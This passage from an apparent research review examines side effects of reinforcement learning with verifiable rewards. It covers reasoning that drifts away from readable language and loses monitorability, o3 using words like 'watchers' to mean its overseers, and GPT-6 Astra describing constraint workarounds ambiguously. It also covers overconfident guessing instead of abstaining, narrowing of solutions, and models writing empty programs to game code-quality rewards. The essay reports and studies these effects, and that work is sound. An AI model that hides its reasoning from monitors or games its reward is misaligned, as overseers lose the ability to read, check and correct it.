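They then compare two kinds of training. They prove that RLVR allows unlimited drift when the reward depends only on the final answer. For example, a series of models could, more and more often, precede the right answer with the string of words that people would be least likely to write. The reward would never fall, but the drift would grow without limit. The proof counts any series of models whose reward never falls as an RLVR run, so it describes what the reward permits. Real training may never go near such a path, especially since reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting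 point.

In supervised fine-tuning, drift from human language has a proven upper limit. The example solutions are a fixed distance from human language, so a model that fits them at least as well as it did at the start of training cannot move arbitrarily far away. However, the limit can be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio between a whole text's probability under human writing and its probability under the example data. If the two probabilities differ by a factor of only 2 per token, the ratio for a 256-token text is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. In practice, whether imitation keeps reasoning readable depends on whether the examples are readable.

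### Must readable reasoning cost reward?

A third theorem shows that for any limit on language drift, some higher limit allows a model to get more reward. The proof blends the best model within the limit with one that always gives the right answer. The blend gets more reward than the best model within the limit, so it must exceed the limit. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers working on the hardest tasks cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

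That conclusion does not follow, because their definition measures the reasoning and the answer together. For a given prompt, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(P(z, y) ‖ π(z, y)) = KL(P(z) ‖ π(z)) + E_z∼P [ KL(P(y | z) ‖ π(y | z)) ]

The first part compares the reasoning, and the second compares the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning. The second can be infinite even if the first is zero.

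Suppose that people reason correctly about a question but miscopy the answer one time in ten, and that a model writes the same reasoning and makes the same kinds of copying error, but less often.

| How often the model states the right answer | Drift in the reasoning | Total language drift |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, the same as people | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 0 | 1.06 |
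| 100% | 0 | Infinite |

The model in the last row writes just what people write but never miscopies an answer. Its language is infinitely far from human language by the definition. The proof relies on this effect, since it requires only that the best model give wrong answers zero probability. The table also shows that a model can get very close to the maximum reward with little drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how quickly the necessary drift grows, and they have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

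They anticipate the objection that the answers alone can produce the divergence, and reply by considering problems that people usually get wrong. If a model kept writing the typical, mistaken human reasoning on such a problem but then gave the right answer, the words of the reasoning would no longer mean to the model what they mean to people.

This is a good argument that the reasoning has to change, but it can change simply by becoming correct. Suppose one person in a hundred solves a problem, and a model writes only the kinds of solution that those people write. The model gets the full reward, and a person might have written any of its solutions. Its language drift is still infinite, because it never writes the failed attempts that make up 99% of what people write. Measured in the other direction, from the model to people, the divergence is only log(100), or 4.6. The theorem therefore leaves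 open whether keeping the reasoning readable lowers the reward, which researchers have to measure by training models.

### Three small models and school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller expect the language of the written reasoning to drift mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour. If the model can already solve a task some of the time, training only has to make the successful behaviour more common, and the language can stay as it was.

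To test this, they trained three small base models, which had learned only to continue text, on the school word problems in GSM8K. They trained each model with RLVR, using DAPO, and separately to imitate the dataset's written solutions. After searching for the best settings, they trained each model both ways with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

The researchers measured legibility by how often other models could guess the original model's final answer from part of its reasoning, whether or not that answer was correct. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each fragment to three small instruction-following models, which did not see the question.

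| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer before training, followed by more text | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Right final answer before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Right final answer after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Right final answer after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility after RLVR compared with imitation | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, for versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

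The legibility figures are areas between two curves, not percentages, and a negative figure means the readers found the RLVR reasoning harder to follow. The first two rows show how much each model could already do. The untrained models often answered a question, then went on to invent and answer new ones, but the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen could therefore make about two thirds of its gain by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve problems they had rarely solved before, and they were the only models whose reasoning became less legible than it did under imitation.

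The changes in wording were modest. In a problem about what a dog groomer charges after a discount, the Llama model called the groomer's price "the cost of the dog" but still reached the right figure. In another problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Gemma wrote that Lily had 100 friends when she had 50, then added 20 and got the correct total for Lily and Amy together. A reader can work out what happened in each case, but the words would mislead anyone who took them literally. To check that the models relied on their reasoning, the researchers replaced it with reasoning from another problem, and the original answer became much less likely.

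The results fit their hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. Qwen was the only model that mostly built on existing skill, but it was also the largest and by far the best at mathematics, so any of these differences could explain its result. The experiment also compared the RLVR models with models that imitated clear human solutions, so it does not show that RLVR made Llama's or Gemma's reasoning less legible than it was before training.

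A further test replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was less readable to the other runs after RLVR than after imitation, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09. For Qwen, it was much more readable after RLVR, with a difference of +0.56. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run had drifted in its own direction, so a model trained on the same tasks might be a poor monitor of another run. Part of the difference could come from the readers' ability, since RLVR left Llama and Gemma worse at mathematics than imitation did and left Qwen better. But the gaps remained, at −0.15, −0.14 and +0.39, when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so ability probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

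### How much a weaker reader can use

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran a related test on larger models. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave partial reasoning to two much smaller models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which tried to finish the problem. Their main score, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the points where the reasoning was cut off. They used only problems that all the large models had solved, so that wrong reasoning would not lower a model's score.

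| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

Among the most accurate models, the two GPT-OSS models rank lowest for the transfer utility of their reasoning, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 rank first and third. Roytburg and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they say in their summary that the best-performing models rank lowest. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.36. That interval is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of comparing only 12 models. The overall ranks for all 12 imply a correlation of about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a trend.

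The ranking of the models is more robust. It was much the same for both small readers and a somewhat stronger third one, and it changed little when the researchers removed the parts of the reasoning in which the answer had already appeared. On mathematics and logic, weak monitors were also better at checking reasoning with high transfer utility, but the link was weaker for questions that depend on facts.

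Transfer utility measures how thoroughly a model shows its work rather than how plainly it writes. Gemma-3-12B used 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716. A short solution in perfect English can score poorly because a small model cannot fill in the missing steps. A person might still prefer it to thousands of words of repetition. No model ranked in the top three for all five of transfer utility, brevity, lack of repetition, lack of backtracking and even spread of information.

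These are finished models with different training histories, so the comparison does not show how RLVR affected any of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, ranks tenth while R1 ranks third, so even training a model to imitate useful reasoning did not reliably make its own reasoning as useful. The study leaves out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

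### Words with private meanings

OpenAI can read the full reasoning of its own models. In a March 2026 post with Apollo Research, it described how the vocabulary of o3, a reasoning model, changed during part of its reinforcement learning. This part was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". As training continued, it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be grading or overseeing it from outside the scenario it was in.

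These words were hard to find because each is ordinary English and fits naturally into a sentence. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice the new uses. They contrast these words with "disclaim" and "illusions", which are easy to spot and sometimes appear in reasoning that has broken down. "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, also acquired a loose sense. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed an evaluation to Redwood. The OpenAI researchers suggest this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use the word for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five test scenarios OpenAI examined, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

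The o3 analysis follows one model through training, so it is better evidence of change than any comparison of finished models. But it covers five scenarios in one run and does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the model's earlier training data.

A simple game shows how a reward for outcomes can change what a word means. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed two agents, an instructor and an executor. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and the executor then pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the button is the right one for the shape, whatever the message said. Let *a* be the probability that the instructor sends the message that is correct in English, and *b* the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. Gradient training changes them at the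 rates

da/dt = b − ½ and db/dt = a − ½

If *a* + *b* starts below 1, both fall to zero. Suppose the executor usually understands English (*b* = 0.6), but the instructor usually sends the wrong message (*a* = 0.3). By the end of training, the instructor always says "push blue" when it wants red, and the executor always pushes red when it hears "push blue". They earn the full reward even though "red" and "blue" have swapped meanings.

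Jacob and colleagues then added a second task, in which each shape goes with the opposite button. It has its own instructor but shares the executor. With both tasks, the instructions keep their English meanings if the two instructors start out alike and the executor starts out better than chance. More varied training also reduced the drift in a strategy game with 500 possible instructions, where neural networks played both roles.

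A language model that reasons in words is in a similar position, because it both writes the message and acts on it, and the reward trains both skills together. But a pretrained model already uses common words in their usual senses, so *a* + *b* starts well above 1, and in this game those meanings would be stable. A word for something without a settled name, such as an unseen grader, has a much weaker established meaning, so training could change it more easily. That would fit the o3 examples, although the game is far too simple to prove this explanation.

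### Foreign words and missing words in recent models

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain some figures on language mixing. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI reports Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones. They were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops.

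The increase did not last. In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports that Apollo found multilingual anomalies in 0.5% of samples, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These are shares of whole samples, so they can't be compared with the earlier shares of tokens, but both models here were measured the same way. Apollo's summary gives no reason for the fall. Because the rate changed sixtyfold between two models released a month apart, the anomalies are unlikely to be a fixed consequence of growing capability.

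Apollo's published findings on later models leave out language mixing. Its sections of OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 and September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give no figure for it.

Astra's reasoning seems to suffer more from missing text than from strange wording. OpenAI found that it gave a monitor less information than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two.

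Astra's wording was also slightly harder to interpret in a test with impossible coding tasks. Sol more openly described workarounds as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented them as a normal way to organise the code. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" but does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. However, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and when it does, a monitor has no reasoning to read.

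### Does reasoning become unreadable by default?

Researchers disagree about what would happen if developers rewarded only answers and did nothing to shape the written reasoning. Some expect the reasoning to drift away from ordinary language by default. They argue that human language stays stable because people need others to understand them, while a model reasoning for itself has no such need. Words would shift in meaning as they do in one person's private notes, and length penalties would encourage shorthand. On this view, a model's reasoning would stay readable only because developers scored it or fine-tuned the model on clear examples.

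R1-Zero and o3 are the best evidence for this view. The R1-Zero developers did not score the content of the reasoning, and it became so hard to read that they changed their method. In o3, the meanings of words shifted before any safety training. Other models are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers rarely publish enough detail to show whether they shaped the reasoning. A finished model's clear English could be its natural tendency or the result of undisclosed training.

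Others think odd reasoning mostly reflects the data a model started from and faults in its training. They point out that many reasoning models from different companies write fairly ordinary English and that o3 is unusual. The odd words in later OpenAI models could come from training on text that o3 wrote, in which case o3 and its successors are one piece of evidence, not several.

They also argue that much of what looks like a new language is human shorthand. In ordering puzzles about animals, DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes shortens "Dog" to "Dg". This makes the text longer for the model, because "Dog" is one token in its vocabulary and "Dg" is two. The abbreviation would save effort for a person writing by hand, which suggests that the model picked up the habit from human notes. The model also uses occasional Chinese words, which have included a character that makes no sense in context but sounds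 like one that does. People make that mistake when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The examples from DeepSeek-V3.2 are good evidence against the model inventing an efficient code, but they are little evidence about "watchers" and "scoreboard", which are spelled normally but have changed meaning. A few words with private meanings don't amount to a private language, since people coin jargon all the time and others learn it. Both sides could be right if reasoning usually keeps its grammar and most of its vocabulary while terms for particular things slowly become harder for outsiders to interpret.

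GPT-6 Astra does not fit easily with the stronger form of the default view. OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text, yet a monitor can read most of it. However, Astra may have started from readable examples or from earlier models' reasoning, which would be consistent with the second view, that a good starting point is enough. More training therefore does not inevitably produce the severe illegibility found in some of GPT-5's reasoning, although it might inevitably produce milder changes in meaning.

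### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct experiment would fine-tune copies of one base model on solutions to the same problems, written either in plain prose or in cryptic shorthand, and then train all of them on hard tasks with a reward for the answer alone. If reasoning drifts by default, even the plain-prose copies should become harder to follow. If the starting data determines the style, each copy should keep the style it started with. Yu and colleagues found that a few dozen explanations before RLVR lastingly changed how much the reasoning mattered to the answer. This makes the second outcome plausible, but they did not measure drift in wording.

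Such an experiment needs several runs from each starting point, to help tell wording that selection favours from undirected drift.

Another test could show whether the model needs the strange wording. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of leading models considerably lowered their performance. But removing a passage removes its content as well as its wording. A more informative test would rewrite each passage in plain English, keep every step, and let the model continue from there. If accuracy did not fall, the model would not need the odd wording. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the rewriting might have lost something or the model might be unused to reading plain text. Giving the model brief practice on rewritten reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations.

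Developers also need to measure directly how much accuracy models lose when they are trained to keep their reasoning readable. They could train matched models with and without a reward for readable reasoning, using the same computing power, and compare accuracy at several strengths of that reward. DeepSeek's small loss comes from one such comparison, which scored one aspect of readability in one way. A loss that grew on harder tasks would support the view that capable models need to stop using ordinary language. If the loss stayed small or disappeared with better training, drift would be a fault that developers could fix without giving up much accuracy.

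All these experiments need to measure meaning as well as style. Researchers could take a term such as "scoreboard" from several stages of training, show readers the sentences around it, and ask what it refers to. Counts of foreign or unusual words would miss a change in what a familiar word refers to. Outside researchers can run this test on open models, but for the largest models they depend on companies to release samples from each stage of training and to state whether any stage rewarded readable reasoning or trained the model to imitate it.

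## What happens to properties that show only across many answers?

No single answer can show whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model states 70% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong, 70% may still have been reasonable. Checking this takes a large set of answers given with 70% confidence, to see whether about 70% of them are right. It also takes many answers to see whether a model responds "I don't know" at the right times, or whether it can solve a problem in more than one way. A verifier that scores one answer at a time cannot measure any of these properties.

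### Why guessing pays

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Abstaining therefore never earns more than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

GRPO turns this difference into pressure against abstaining. Suppose eight of 16 attempts at a question are guesses, one of which is right, and the other eight abstain. The correct guess gets an advantage of +3.87, and every other attempt gets −0.26. The eight guesses average +0.26, so the update favours guessing even though seven of them were wrong. If no guess is right, all the advantages are zero, so the group does not discourage guessing.

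This reward directly favours guessing, but it doesn't depend on stated confidence or on which of several correct solutions a model uses, so changes in those are drift. For example, "12, and I'm certain" gets the same reward as "12, but I'm only 20% sure".

### A reward for honest confidence

A small addition to the reward makes confidence count. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer. They then subtracted the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

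R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

which is highest when *q* = *p*. With a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% is the best choice:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and point out that some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 even with honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is higher.

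The Brier penalty does not make abstaining worthwhile. A guess with a 5% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 5% earns 0.0025 on average, slightly more than the zero for abstaining. But the user can now see from the stated confidence that the answer is a guess.

### Calibration before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

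| Measure | Untrained model | Reward for correctness only | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Correct answers on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration, as the paper's summary states, but only outside the training task. A second experiment, with mathematics, showed the same pattern. Ordinary RLVR reduced calibration error from 0.39 to 0.26 in mathematics but raised it from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects.

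A model that stated full confidence in every answer would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. For the model trained on correctness alone, that would be 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, which matches the calibration errors in the table. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The error on HotpotQA apparently fell because more answers were right, not because the model got better at telling which ones were right.

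The researchers asked this model to state its confidence only in the tests, never during training. Selection therefore could not have acted on those statements, and the extra confidence must have been a side effect of learning to answer questions. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty first helped little, lowering the error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that overconfidence can also grow on the kind of task a model trains on. After they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.88 to 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, presumably because confidence grew faster than accuracy.

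The two studies disagree about how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be better calibrated. Damani and colleagues found that the Brier penalty lowered accuracy on the training task by less than one percentage point. When Ma and colleagues used the same reward, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks ended 4.3 points below that of their own method, which matched ordinary GRPO. They explain that a model's answers tend to be right more often when it is more confident, so an update that makes an overconfident model less confident also makes some right answers less likely. Their method rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and each reward changes only its own part of the output. Their findings are compatible with the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which concerns the best possible policy and not how training moves towards it.

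Later methods mostly refine the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines a correctness reward with a Brier score. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained to write their confidence as text use only a handful of values. Its method instead reads confidence from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens, which allows finer distinctions.

### Problems without an answer

Most training sets give a model no reason to abstain, because every problem has an answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems to measure the effect. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know, but that reply earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

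All four models became less likely to decline unanswerable problems. On one set of word problems, the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%. Answering earned more reward than declining on every training problem, and the models carried this behaviour over to problems where no answer could be right. Similarly, bug-fixing models trained only on faulty programs learned to edit correct ones.

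Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, often by deleting a necessary fact. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers. The problem gives the average of the rest but not where the list starts. A model with ordinary training assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

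| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on MATH-500, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% |

The smallest model learned to decline only when the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. Accuracy fell more on some other tests, such as GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost five points. The researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems and found that about 13% did not meet their standard, so training sometimes rewarded the wrong response.

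The models also began to decline factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them. Song and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well.

### False answers in commercial models

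OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) drew attention to the problem in commercial reasoning models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 gave false answers at twice the rate of its predecessor, o1.

| Model | Right answers on PersonQA | False answers on PersonQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If these figures are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 37% of them, while o3 did so for 8%. That fits OpenAI's comment that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less, but wrote that more research was needed to explain the results. The models differ in many ways, so the figures do not show that a reward for correctness caused the change.

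Some models in 2026 are much better at declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on difficult factual questions by adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving nothing for an abstention. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the company introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

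As of the start of November 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) was 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Version 1.1 is harder than the previous version because it omits questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 68%, but scored 46, which means that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and abstained or answered in part on the rest. Leading models can evidently answer many questions correctly and still abstain instead of guessing, though we can't tell from the scores which training methods produced this.

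### Fewer ways to be right

Counting different solutions requires a rule for when two of them are the same. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built five kinds of task in which the verifier identifies which solution was given as well as checking it. In a graph-colouring task, each valid colouring is a separate solution. In an arithmetic puzzle, 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 count as the same. In a Python task, the model writes a function that finds a divisor of each of four numbers, and two programs count as the same if they return the same four divisors. The other two tasks are choosing steps to solve an equation and choosing ingredients for a meal.

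If *q_c* is the share of correct answers that use solution *c*, the measure of variety is

1 − Σ_c q_c²

which is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. It is 0.5 when two solutions are equally common, and 0.18 when one of them accounts for 90% of correct answers. Because it ignores wrong answers, it does not rise merely because a model becomes more accurate.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three reinforcement learning algorithms, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so on as few as 22.

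Seven leading models from 2026 also showed little variety in their correct answers, which were as concentrated as if each model had between 1.2 and 1.5 equally common solutions per problem. Sampling more answers added little variety. In 512 attempts at each of the easiest Python problems, GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer than four different solutions on average, although more than 200 existed. These models were not compared with their versions from before training, so RLVR may not be the main reason for the low variety.

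### Why equal rewards do not keep solutions equally common

The reward does not favour this narrowing. Every policy that is always right earns the same reward, and with a KL penalty the best one keeps correct solutions in their original proportions. Ma and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they state that the best policy under a correctness reward must put all its probability on one correct response.

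The narrowing comes instead from the tendency of gradient steps to widen a common solution's lead over a rarer one. Suppose that a model uses solution A in 30% of attempts and solution B in 20%, and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. In the simplest model of training, with one adjustable number for each output and no sampling noise, the lead grows as follows:

| Pass rate | A's share of correct answers |
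|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

Sampling makes it harder for a rare solution to recover. A solution with a 1% probability appears in only 15% of groups of 16 attempts, and one with a 0.1% probability in fewer than 2%. When it is absent, training can strengthen only its competitors. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to a solution shrinks towards zero as the solution becomes rarer. This kind of drift therefore favours solutions the model was already more likely to produce.

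### Keeping more than one solution

The researchers' remedy stores one example of each correct solution that the model finds for a training problem. During the rest of the run, the model also practises all the stored solutions equally often, however rarely it now produces them. They compared this with a version that stores only the first correct solution to each problem, using Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Training | Chance that two correct answers differ | Problems solved in at least one of eight attempts |
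|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.004 | 44% |
| One stored solution per problem | 0.218 | 71% |
| All discovered solutions, practised equally | 0.372 | 80% |

More than half the gain in variety came from repeating a single past success, so part of the benefit may come from learning the task better. Training the ordinary model 50% longer changed neither measure much. Sampling from it at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, did not restore the lost variety either.

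A KL penalty also preserved variety, but it usually lowered accuracy somewhat. It can preserve only the variety in the starting model, while stored examples can also preserve solutions that the model discovers in training. On the Python and meal tasks, where the starting model already used many solutions, the penalty worked better than the stored examples.

The measured gain depends on what counts as a different solution. On harder Python problems, it nearly disappeared when the researchers treated the two members of a factor pair, such as 3 and 6 for 18, as the same answer. To test whether variety was useful, they removed one option from each task, such as a colour, and checked whether any of four earlier correct answers was still valid. Practising the stored solutions raised the chance that at least one was by about 20 percentage points in graph colouring and 10 in the arithmetic and meal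 tasks, but made almost no difference in solving equations.

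## Can the missing properties be added to the reward?

Some attempts to score properties the verifier leaves out have worked. Damani and colleagues' discriminator kept bug fixes small, R1's language reward reduced the mixing of languages, and Yu and colleagues' added rewards made models rely more on their reasoning. But each new score is another automatic check with its own gaps, which a model can also exploit during training.

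### Rewards from program analysers

A program analyser checks code without running it and flags likely faults, such as mismatched types or known security weaknesses. The simplest quality reward is higher when the analyser flags fewer faults, so an empty program gets the highest reward because it has nothing to flag.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) introduces REAL, a method that combines unit tests with program analysis. Kadam reports that rewarding code quality alone led the model to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. Security rewards have the same weakness, since a program that does nothing is hard to attack. In one re-evaluation that Kadam cites, 37% to 60% of the outputs classed as secure did not work.

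Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality that the training did not target. For most methods, nobody knows whether improving one quality, such as security, also made the code slower or harder to read.

Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, using a reward for programs that passed the tests and had no analyser findings. In the evaluation, each model wrote four programs per task, and a ranker chose one using the visible tests and the analysers. These are the results for the 31-billion-parameter model:

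| Measure | Before training | After training | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | ±2.2 |
| Programs with a security issue | 35.6% | 27.7% | ±2.9 |
| Cognitive complexity | 8.9 | 8.4 | ±0.9 |
| Readability score from a language model (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 4.51 | ±0.11 |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 55.4% | 56.2% | ±7.4 |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% | 38.2% | ±3.8 |

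Only the first two measures, which use the same analysers as the reward, improved clearly. The last two use security tests or real attacks. The other model's readability score also rose, by 0.17 points, but human ratings for the two models together showed no clear gain. Most of the improvement had already come from choosing among four programs. Single programs from the untrained 31-billion-parameter model had an average readability score of 3.74.

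*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) reported a better result, with expert annotators confirming that a code-quality reward had improved the code. Analyser rewards can therefore produce improvements that people notice, but the analyser's own count is a poor measure of their size.

### Why a new check moves the boundary

Suppose a developer adds a quality score *a* to the original reward *r*, with weight λ. For a small update, the Price equation gives the change in any trait *t* as

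ΔT ≈ η · [Cov(t, r) + λ · Cov(t, a)]

A trait unrelated to passing will now change if it correlates with the new score. For example, if *a* counts comments without scoring their usefulness, comments that repeat the code will become more common, because they are an easy way to raise the count.

The more closely a score matches the missing property, the more of the gap it closes. A test can directly measure whether a function changes the caller's list, unlike readability, by comparing the list before and after the call. This leaves little room for exploitation on the tested inputs.

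GRPO can also give a minor score a lot of influence. When every attempt in a group passes, the original reward is the same for all of them, so any difference in *a* determines the whole update. Suppose half the attempts have a total reward of 0.80 and half have 0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the programs had worked and half had failed. Small errors in the quality score can then change the update as much as broken code would.

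### Adding scores or multiplying them

The method in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum of unit-test results, findings from a code analyser, closeness to a reference model and optional scores for particular tasks. The alternative is a gate, which counts quality only if the program passes its tests. Let *pass* be 1 or 0, and let *Q* be a quality score between 0 and 1. Then

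sum: R = w · pass + (1 − w) · Q

gate: R = pass × Q

With *w* = 0.6, three programs would earn these rewards:

| Program | Passes | Quality | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | Yes | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Tangled but correct | Yes | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Empty | No | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The sum ranks the programs sensibly, but it can still train a model to submit empty programs for hard problems. Suppose the model's real attempts at a hard problem have a quality of 0.5 and pass 20% of the time. They earn an average of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.32, while an empty program reliably earns 0.40. In general, the empty program earns more whenever the pass rate is below (1 − w)(1 − Q)/w, which is one third here. Under the gate, real attempts earn 0.10 on average and the empty program earns nothing.

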